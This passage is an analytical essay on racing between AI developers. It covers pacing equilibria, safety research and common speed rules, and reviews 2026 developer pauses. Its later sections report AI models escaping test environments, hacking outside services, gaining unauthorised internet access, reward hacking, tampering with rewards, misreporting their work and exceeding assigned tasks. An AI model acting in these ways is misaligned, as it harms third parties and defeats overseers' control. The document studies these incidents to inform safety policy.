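Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms below the threshold race up to it, and two equally capable firms at the threshold both advance at speed $g$ to stay on it. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait. Equally capable firms above the threshold pause until it reaches them, unless the threshold is so far below that they would rather race.

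### When pacing pays

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant $h$ a year, and both firms start at the threshold with a profit of 1 a year. If they pace, profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ with no danger, and each firm's future profits are worth

$$P=\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}e^{g(\alpha-\beta)t}\,dt=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

If they race, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$, but the chance that no disaster has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-ht}$. The value is

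$$R=\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}e^{(\alpha-\beta)t}e^{-ht}\,dt=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+h}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when $r-g(\alpha-\beta)\le r-(\alpha-\beta)+h$, or

$$h\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that the firms give up by pacing. If $\alpha-\beta$ is 0.1 a year, the hazard must be at least 5% a year when $g=0.5$, but only 2% when $g=0.8$. Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth.

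This inequality compares what the firms earn if both pace with what they earn if both race. By itself it doesn't show that pacing is an equilibrium, because one firm might gain by breaking away. But in this game the other firm sees the break immediately and races too, so the first firm never gets a real lead and earns only $R$. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a pacing equilibrium exists exactly when the inequality holds, but the firms may not choose it.

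To see when racing is also an equilibrium, take a firm on the threshold that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If it races, its profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ and it faces the hazard $h$. If it paces for a while, its profits grow at only $g\alpha-\beta$, but there is no danger. It prefers to keep racing as long as $h\le(1-g)\alpha$. This gives three regions, shown here for $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.2$:

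| Equilibria | Hazard if $g=0.5$ | Hazard if $g=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Racing but not pacing | Below 5% | Below 2% |
| Both | 5–15% | 2–6% |
| Pacing but not racing | Above 15% | Above 6% |

In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced (except at its lower edge, where they are indifferent), but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down, its rival keeps racing and draws level, and the leader then has to race again. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down. The firms are in the same kind of stag hunt that Carlsmith describes between countries.

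Firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. When the firms are patient enough and the hazard is in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both do better than they would by pacing. The turns are far apart, and each firm tolerates the other's turn because it will get its own later.

### Research that raises the threshold, and research that lowers the hazard

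Safety research could raise $g$, which would let firms safely build more capable systems sooner, or lower $h$, which would make exceeding the threshold less dangerous. These two changes have opposite effects on firms' behaviour.

For the firms in the table with $g=0.5$ and a hazard of 8%, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Research that raises $g$ to 0.8 rules out racing as an equilibrium, while research that instead halves the hazard to 4% rules out pacing.

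Halving the hazard might still lower the overall risk. If the firms would have raced anyway, it cuts the chance of disaster within ten years from 55% to 33%. If they would otherwise have paced, it raises that chance from zero to 33%. So the research lowers the risk on average only if the firms had less than about a 40% chance of pacing without it.

The same contrast appears when the firms are already above the threshold. If they discount profits at 15% a year, two equally capable firms facing an 8% hazard would pause for up to 2.3 years while safety caught up. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.6 extends this to 3.1 years, and the threshold also closes any given distance sooner. Cutting the hazard to 6% shortens the longest pause to 0.9 years, and the firms race if safety would take longer than that to catch up.

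This contrast is similar to the one in the one-shot race, between research that makes safety easier and research that protects careless teams. Here too, many real findings would do some of both. Evidence about the danger can also help, as in the race between states. Firms will race if they think an 8% hazard is only 4%, and correcting that belief makes pacing possible.

### When safety progress is nearly as fast as a race

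With a constant hazard, both limits in the table shrink towards zero as $g$ approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress rules out racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard instead starts at zero on the threshold and rises slowly enough in proportion to the distance above it, racing remains an equilibrium however close $g$ gets to 1. When $g$ is close to 1, racing firms move away from the threshold so slowly that most of the danger lies far in the future, when the profits at stake are heavily discounted. With the numbers used here, racing remains an equilibrium at any speed of safety progress if the hazard rises by no more than 1.5 percentage points for each unit of distance.

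The race that survives is much less dangerous, though. Suppose the hazard rises by one point per unit. Racing firms are $(1-g)t$ units above the threshold after $t$ years, so the chance of disaster by then is

$$1-e^{-0.01(1-g)t^2/2}.$$

Over ten years this is 22% if $g=0.5$ and 5% if $g=0.9$. Over twenty years it is 63% and 18%. Pacing also becomes an equilibrium at the higher speed, but not at the lower one.

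Faster safety progress therefore lowers the risk here even if the firms never stop racing. That benefit disappears if the hazard is constant, because a firm slightly above the threshold is then in as much danger as one far above it. How much research helps in a race depends heavily on which assumption about the hazard is closer to the truth, and nobody has the data to determine that.

### Hidden capabilities

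Firms can't always see what their rivals are building. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of their model in which a new system stays hidden for a fixed delay before its release. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unnoticed throughout the delay and gain a lead that its rival can never close.

Pacing fails whatever the delay if the hazard is below the lower limit, and is an equilibrium with any delay if the hazard is at or above the upper limit. In between, pacing works only if the delay is short enough. For the same firms, with $g=0.5$ and a hazard of 8%, the longest workable delay is about 3.1 years. Raising $g$ to 0.6 extends it to 6.5 years, while cutting the hazard to 6% shortens it to one year. Safety progress therefore lets an arrangement survive more secrecy, but if going beyond the threshold becomes less dangerous, firms need to see more of each other's work.

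Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside organisation such as METR place evaluators inside the company. In the one-shot race, knowing each other's capabilities usually made teams more reckless, but firms that can respond to each other can use that knowledge to hold back. This makes research on measuring capabilities look more useful, at least if rivals would use the measurements to enforce restraint.

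*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never start again. There, too, the race is more dangerous when firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Each may keep going in the hope that the other will stop first, and together they push the technology further than they would if each could immediately see whether the other had stopped.

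The delay model assumes that a system creates no danger before its release. This assumption would fail if a system escaped during training or testing, and shortening the delay wouldn't prevent such an escape.

### What the game leaves out

The game has only two firms, and both understand the danger. A third firm that didn't believe in the danger would race regardless of what the others did. Once it was in the lead, slowing down would cost the others profits without lowering the hazard.

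Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is. If they overestimated it even slightly, they would stay just above the true threshold. With a constant hazard of 8%, they would have a 55% chance of disaster over ten years, the same as if they had raced. Careful firms therefore depend on good risk evaluation, and an error could be worse than in a race because nobody would see a reason to slow down.

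The firms care only about their own profits. At a hazard of 4% and $g=0.5$, both prefer racing, even though the chance of disaster within ten years is one in three. If disaster meant human extinction, almost everyone else would want them to pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they gave some weight to the harm to others. Otherwise someone would have to impose a limit. Their game has no government that could do this, though Gan's model of the race does.

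For safety research, the most important omission is that nobody chooses $g$. The threshold rises at the same rate whether the firms race or pause. This assumes, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, that a firm moving half as fast will have twice as much safety progress to draw on when it reaches each capability level. But if safety research needs ever more capable systems, a pause would also slow the threshold's rise. In the extreme case, where safety advances only when capabilities do, pausing would achieve nothing. Carlsmith's hope of using AI systems for alignment research lies between these cases, since a pause at the right level could leave developers with systems capable enough to do the research but not yet capable enough to take over.

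A firm that could choose how much to spend on $g$ might spend too little, because the threshold protects its rival just as well. Outside researchers who publish their work could make up some of the shortfall, but they would raise the threshold for both firms only if both used the results.

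## The same safety research under a race and under a common rule

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot affect how fast safety improves. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes that rate depend on how much computing power each laboratory gives to safety research. He then compares the same safety effort in a race and under a common rule on speed. In his main example, extra safety research reduces risk far more in the race than under the rule, but the rule alone reduces risk more than the research does.

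### Three uses of computing power

Three laboratories each divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research (making AI more capable) and safety research. In the race, each gives 45% to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they appear in the example of a cap on each company's risk.

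Computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research only doubles the speed of that research, so a laboratory has to sharply cut the share of its computing power used for it to slow down much. Cutting that share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22.1 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge $S$, which lowers the danger of every later system. If $F$ is the level of capability and $\dot F$ the speed at which it rises, the monthly hazard is

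$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

The first term, $h(F)$, is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, and it lasts as long as the system does. The second is the danger of training a stronger system. The total hazard over the takeoff is $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. A probability of 75% corresponds to $H=\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

If a laboratory gives a share $s$ of its computing power to safety, $S$ grows each month by

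$$0.086\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{s/0.05}\right).$$

With the usual 5% of computing power dedicated to safety research, a year of research removes 64% of all later hazard. Raising the share to 25% makes knowledge grow only 1.62 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns.

Slowing down therefore lets laboratories learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them for longer to the systems they already have.

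### Why a racing laboratory won't wait

Each laboratory wants to avoid a catastrophe, finish soon and win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. The prize doesn't always go to whoever finishes first. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a laboratory because it discounts the future, and another 2.5% because it improves the odds of winning the prize. Against this 2.75%, the laboratory weighs the extra hazard. But its own system causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay on its part removes only a third of what a month's delay by everyone would. It will wait only if a month's delay by all three laboratories would lower $H$ by at least

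$$3\times 2.75\%=8.25\%,$$

which Gan rounds to 8.3%. (These are amounts of $H$, so 8.3% means a fall of 0.083. Starting from a 75% risk of catastrophe, that is about two percentage points.)

Under a common rule, all three laboratories slow down together. Their odds of winning the prize don't change, so a month's delay loses them only the 0.25%, and the industry counts the full reduction in hazard. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers $H$ by just 0.25%, a thirty-third of the reduction a racing laboratory would need.

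The two thresholds lead to very different speeds:

| | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

How much of the danger comes from the prize depends on which incentive changes first. In the second row, the prize appears to be the main cause. But if laboratories still competed for the prize and each counted its own hazard in full, they would use 3.1% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk would be 33%. The race happens only if laboratories both compete for the prize and disregard most of the harm they cause.

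The risk also depends on the number of laboratories. With two, the race takes 27.7 months and the risk is 53%. The risk rises to 81% with four laboratories, each putting everything except its safety share into capability research.

### Five times as much computing power for safety

Now suppose every laboratory has to give more of its computing power to safety:

| Share for safety | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under the rule |
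|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Going from 5% to 25% lowers the risk by 21.4 percentage points in the race and by 1.7 points under the rule, so the same effort prevents more than twelve times as much risk in the race. The relative cuts are almost the same, at about 29%, but this is partly a coincidence, since going from 5% to 10% cuts the risk by 10% in the race and 14% under the rule.

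The laboratories in the race also speed up. With 25% of computing power in safety, they put the other 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers, which shortens the takeoff to about 16 months. If they had kept the capability share at 50%, Gan's equations would give a risk of about 46%. Speeding up therefore loses about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk, or 7 to 8 percentage points. A rule that only stopped laboratories from going faster than before would prevent that loss.

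Such a rule resembles the policy in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), where a regulator takes the extra computing power for safety from customers and keeps capability on its original schedule. Customers lose services worth about two months of their usual supply during the takeoff. The risk falls from 75% to 51% if the laboratories do more of the safety work early, when it can protect against more of the later hazard.

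The common rule alone removes 69 points, more than three times what the extra safety computing removes in the race. Crediting all 69 points to governance would be misleading, because the rule works by letting safety research continue for 69 months instead of 18. If safety research produced no knowledge, a slower takeoff would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and neither a racing laboratory nor the whole industry would want to slow down.

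### Better research instead of more of it

A law could require laboratories to spend more on safety, but outside researchers are more likely to help by making each month of safety work more productive. Gan varies this productivity while keeping the safety share at 5%:

| Productivity compared with the baseline | Risk if the research share stays at 50% | Research share laboratories choose | Risk in the race | Risk under the rule |
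|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 3.5% |

If research becomes a quarter more productive and nobody changes speed, the risk falls from 75.0 to 63.0, a drop of 12.0 points. But with the extra knowledge, another month's delay removes less hazard, so racing laboratories become less willing to wait. They raise their research share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66.1, a drop of 8.9 points. Their response cancels 3.1 of the 12.0 points, or 26%.

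In the rows with better research, the loss is 26–34%. The loss would probably be larger in the last row if laboratories could go faster, but they have already taken all the computing power that used to serve customers.

This response is much milder than in the one-shot race between two teams, where protection for careless teams made a catastrophe more likely. Better research can also slow a race down if research was weak to begin with. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, no delay is worth the 8.3% that a racing laboratory demands, so all three laboratories go as fast as they can. Raising productivity to the baseline makes some delay worthwhile, and the risk falls by 14.1 points, compared with 10.7 if laboratories had used a 50% research share throughout.

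Under the rule, laboratories use much of the benefit of better safety research to finish sooner. Doubling the research's productivity lowers the risk by only 2.3 percentage points, but it shortens the takeoff from 69 months to about 40. The shorter wait also lowers an average person's chance of dying during it by about 1.8 points, using Carlsmith's figure of a 0.75% chance of dying each year.

### A rule with only a year to spare

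A country that wanted to stay ahead could not, acting alone, follow a rule that stretches the takeoff to 69 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. Gan therefore also looks for the best common rule that delays the takeoff by at most 12 months. Under that rule, laboratories would use 7.7% of their computing power for capability research, the takeoff would last 30 months, and the risk would be 47%.

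This rule removes 28 points instead of 69, not much more than the 21 points that extra safety computing removes in the race. Most of governance's apparent advantage over research therefore comes from the years of delay that only an international agreement could provide.

Research is also worth much more under the limited rule than under the full one. With 7.7% for capability research and 25% for safety, Gan's equations give a risk of about 16%:

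| | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 25% for safety | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 75.0% | 53.6% | 21.4 points |
| Rule with at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| Rule with no limit on delay | 5.8% | 4.1% | 1.7 points |

The limited rule leaves much of the risk for research to reduce. It also gives the extra research 30 months to accumulate and stops laboratories from using the safety gain to move faster. Research therefore does the most good under a moderately strict rule, for much the same reason that a fixed shift along a logistic curve changes the probability most when success and failure are about equally likely.

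The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule like this, under which companies would have to give, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a version with the same 7.7% and 25% as the example above.

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results of everything they do with the safety share, to keep them from passing off capability research as safety research. If a company used the share to improve its AI, its competitors could copy the improvements. The requirement might make the safety research worse, because companies wouldn't want to test their most advanced methods in public. The project would start with a 5% minimum and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

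### One careful laboratory, and the White House Accord

One laboratory can also slow down alone. If it cuts its research share to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. Most of this fall comes from having one fewer dangerous project, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't respond.

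Less drastic restraint slows the rivals even less. When one laboratory goes down to 10%, the others use 46%, and the risk is 68%. In the baseline, a very small cut would not affect them. If the prize mattered less relative to the rest of a laboratory's value, a small cut would make them speed up slightly.

Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laboratories in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole takeoff and can't reward or punish each other along the way. Gan therefore probably understates what a careful laboratory could achieve if its rivals could see it slow down and were willing to do the same.

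Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement on safety controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Because the accord doesn't limit speed, a racing laboratory gains as much from going faster as it did before, and Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. Turning its commitments into law wouldn't change this.

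The accord could still reduce the risk. If the audits led every laboratory to give 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall by the same 21 points as before, although the accord doesn't require that share. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work. An auditor who found a serious problem might also persuade a company to delay a system, which would slow development, but the model leaves out this effect.

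He finds one substitute for a rule, the immediate publication of all capability findings. If every laboratory did this, none could get ahead and each would bear the full consequences of its own research, so they would choose the same speed as under the common rule. In reality, companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Where the numbers come from

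All these percentages depend on how productive safety research is, and Gan says in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. So he works backwards from the AI Futures Project's example, in which the cap lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and calculates how much progress safety research would have to make during the pause.

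The AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and offers its figures only as an example. Its 40% also describes a risk limit rather than a pause, and a limit would give companies reasons to choose safer designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw a model that misbehaved. If some of the reduction in risk came from these measures, research is less productive than Gan assumes. If the pause alone would lower the risk only to 60%, for example, the correct row in the productivity table is the one where laboratories race as fast as they can and the risk is 89%.

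Gan's estimate of how much research reduces the risk is far higher than the career calculators' estimates. If each doubling of cumulative research removes 5–10% of the risk, it would take 10 to 20 doublings to match the 64% that a single year removes in his model. His estimate may be reasonable for a period when AI systems do much of the work, but we can infer little from his results about the value of a researcher's work today.

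Gan also assumes that laboratories will race, rather than predicting it. He supposes that they put half of their computing power into capability research, then works out how much the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The 8.3% threshold follows from this assumption, so it isn't evidence that laboratories will divide their computing power this way.

Gan's model is even less useful for predicting whether laboratories would choose to do more safety research. Laboratories in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, so a laboratory free to choose would move all its customers' computing power into safety. Gan avoids this unrealistic result by fixing the safety share. A real company needs income from customers to pay for its chips, and might take the extra computing power for safety from capability research or refuse to provide it.

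### Could anyone go that slowly?

Under the full common rule, laboratories cut capability research from half of their computing power to less than a thousandth and keep it there for almost six years. Their total computing power still doubles every six months and ends up about 2,900 times as large. Investors might not pay for that growth if the systems were hardly improving.

Most of the extra time also comes when AI is still relatively weak. By Gan's equations, the laboratories have covered only about 5% of the distance to top-expert-level AI halfway through the 69 months. The model assumes that what they learn from these early systems protects just as well against much stronger ones. The AI Futures Project thinks this is the wrong time to slow down, because the danger is greatest late in the takeoff, when more capable systems could also help with safety. If safety knowledge from early systems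 is less useful for stronger ones, the 5.8% risk estimate is too low.

However, Gan's rule maximises the laboratories' own profits, which leave out most of what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. A government that counted those losses would accept even more delay for the same reduction in risk.

### Lower risks and faster takeoffs

People who find a 75% risk implausible can use Gan's second set of numbers, which starts from 25%. A racing laboratory then waits for a month if universal delay would lower $H$ by at least 1.7%, about seven times the threshold under a common rule. The rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the first set. The prize matters less in this case, and each laboratory's disregard for the harm to others matters more.

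Safety research still prevents more risk under a race than under a common rule. In the version where the regulator holds capability to its original schedule, extra safety computing lowers the risk from 25% to 14%. If racing laboratories cancelled a third of that reduction by speeding up, about 7 percentage points would remain. Under the rule, only 3.8 points of risk remain, so even perfect research couldn't prevent as much.

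Below a starting risk of about 12%, the model stops working as intended. Laboratories would then want to spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even if there were no prize for finishing early, so no prize can explain the 50% that Gan assumes. The typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey, who gave a figure of 5%, may therefore be outside the range it covers. (The survey question wasn't limited to a full-speed takeoff, where the risk should be higher.)

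The calibration also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. When the same total danger falls in a shorter period, each month with a dangerous system is worse, and a laboratory gains more by getting through quickly. In a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals used 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. If the prize instead rewards a head start as much as it does in the main example, all three laboratories go as fast as possible and finish in seven months with a 77% risk. The common rule would still lower this risk to about 10%.

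### Does research help in a race?

In Gan's example, it helps a great deal. Suppose a common rule with no limit on delay has a 10% chance of coming about. Moving every laboratory from 5% to 25% for safety would lower total risk by

$$0.9\times21.4+0.1\times1.7=19.4 \text{ percentage points},$$

and all but a fraction of a point of this comes from the race. Advocates would have to raise the chance of the rule by 28 percentage points to match it. That may be easier or harder than getting every laboratory to spend five times as much of its computing power on safety, which would itself probably take a law.

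With these numbers, racing laboratories cancel at most about a third of the safety gain by going faster. That is a good reply to people who think they would cancel all of it. It is a weaker reply to the argument that careful laboratories will fall behind, because safety research in this model takes computing power from customers and never slows a laboratory down. The model also cannot show research undermining an informal agreement to go slowly, as it sometimes does in Fudenberg and Koh's game, because the racing laboratories have no such agreement.

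The risk also depends on how many laboratories act on the research. With their speeds unchanged, the risk would fall from 75% to about 68% if only one of the three raised its safety share to 25%, and to 46% if all three did.

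## What developers did with safety findings in 2026

The events of 2026 give some evidence of whether competing laboratories act on safety findings, and for how long. Almost all of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which took at least eight steps that gave up training time or delayed a product:

| Step | What prompted it | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: discarded recent training of a new model | Signs of cheating on training tasks | Three days of training | Training resumed from an earlier copy |
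| Anthropic, April: froze changes to its training tasks | Faults appearing faster than staff could fix them | About a month | Tasks returned once fixed |
| OpenAI, August: paused some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on another company | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, August: delayed GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests of its hacking ability | Some weeks | Release on 3 September |
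| Anthropic, August: paused riskier training tasks | Break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | Most training resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September: stopped training its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access by a model in training | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September: shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | Open-ended | No October release |
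| Anthropic, November: delayed training its next model | No specific incident, by its own account | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |

### After the incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced the pause, Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products were continuing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the large run had restarted under new safety requirements but that some small experimental runs were still on hold.

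The September stop was broader. On 20 September, a model in training gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It had added monitoring after July because it had discovered the Hugging Face attack so late, and the quick alert suggests that it had learned from that delay. But the two incidents were very different, and the second may just have been easier to spot.

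During its 11-day pause in training frontier models, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems and fixed those they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

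OpenAI's disclosure of its incidents led Anthropic to discover its own. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days later, on 23 July, and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest case, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. So a safety finding can spread quickly between rivals when one of them publishes it, even without a rule requiring it.

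However, the two companies drew different conclusions from their incidents. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block attempts to escape from them.

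### Acting on tests alone

A pause after an accident is weak evidence that research changes behaviour, because the accident may have been the main reason for the pause. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes steps the company took before it knew of any incident.

In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. They discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. By spring, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on some models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It froze changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair.

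In April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had returned to their previous work by early summer. The shift was a substantial sacrifice for a company competing with other developers, and it came months before the public knew of any reason for it.

Testing also led OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that after a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered the release, which came 27 days after OpenAI's statement. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The pause after the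 Hugging Face attack had also held up the release, so the evaluations explain only part of the delay.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had intended to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Astra was not the model in the September incident.

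Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and making sure it stayed within its limits. This resembles Leike's performance tax. OpenAI gave up a planned product rather than release a model that fell short on safety.

Cancelling a release protects customers, but all the incidents above happened during training or testing. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies a lower bar for internal use. OpenAI does run an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it.

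Tests alone therefore changed what these companies did, but mostly by leading to repairs and later releases. The two widest interruptions to OpenAI's training both followed incidents. But Anthropic's November delay held up the training of an entire new model without a specific incident, though the summer's events had made such a decision much easier to defend.

### What the delays cost

Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

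Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, more than a quarter of such a lead, although the first halted only part of the company's training.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical that Anthropic sacrificed much by its delay. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The article asks how anyone outside the company could know that it had delayed anything, since only Anthropic knows the original schedule.

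Besides making the announcement, Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month to better protect it against theft. A false statement to them could have had legal consequences, so the company probably did move the date. But the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

Not all of Anthropic's rivals slowed down when it did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. That fits the worry that cautious companies may lose ground, but a few weeks of releases can't show whether Anthropic's caution will reduce its influence.

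### What the time bought

The companies spent at least some of the time on safety. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). OpenAI used the Hugging Face attack to build a test of whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the attack, tried to do so in 56% of test runs without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra tried in none.

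However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a different kind of unauthorised attack in a simulation. A company can train a model to behave well on tests for problems it already knows about without making the model safer in every situation. The institute's result is a reason to give OpenAI's own figures less weight, even if they are accurate.

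Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without the research or the pauses. The closest thing to a comparison is an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that had rewarded cheating or were open to it. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

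This is fairly good evidence that removing faulty tasks helps, and therefore that the April freeze helped. The experiment probably overstates the benefit, because only a fraction of the tasks would have been faulty without the freeze. Anthropic also ran the experiment on its own models, and it doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

None of this measures a change in the probability of existential catastrophe. At the rate of learning that Gan assumes for an AI takeoff, six more weeks of ordinary safety research would remove roughly 11% of the hazard from a laboratory's later systems. Nobody has measured that rate of learning, and a delay by one company leaves its rivals' systems as dangerous as before unless the rivals use the results of its research.

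### Safeguards with gaps

A company that adopts a safeguard may not apply it fully. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Some of Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use for longer.

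In other cases developers had no finding to adopt. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests it ran before releasing its models "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour behind the summer's incidents. Better research might have prevented those incidents, but so might wider use of the company's existing review process, which had covered only a sample of test records, usually after the tests had run.

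A formula that treats adoption as a yes-or-no decision by a company's leaders will overstate the benefit of safety research if the adopted safeguard doesn't cover the most dangerous uses.

### Safety research by AI systems

The amount of usable research may soon grow much faster than the number of researchers. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude devise methods for reducing alignment failures and rejected any that damaged a chosen set of the model's abilities. Anthropic called the findings encouraging. Earlier that year, its *Alignment Science Blog* described an AI agent that automates part of safety fine-tuning, the further training that corrects unwanted behaviour.

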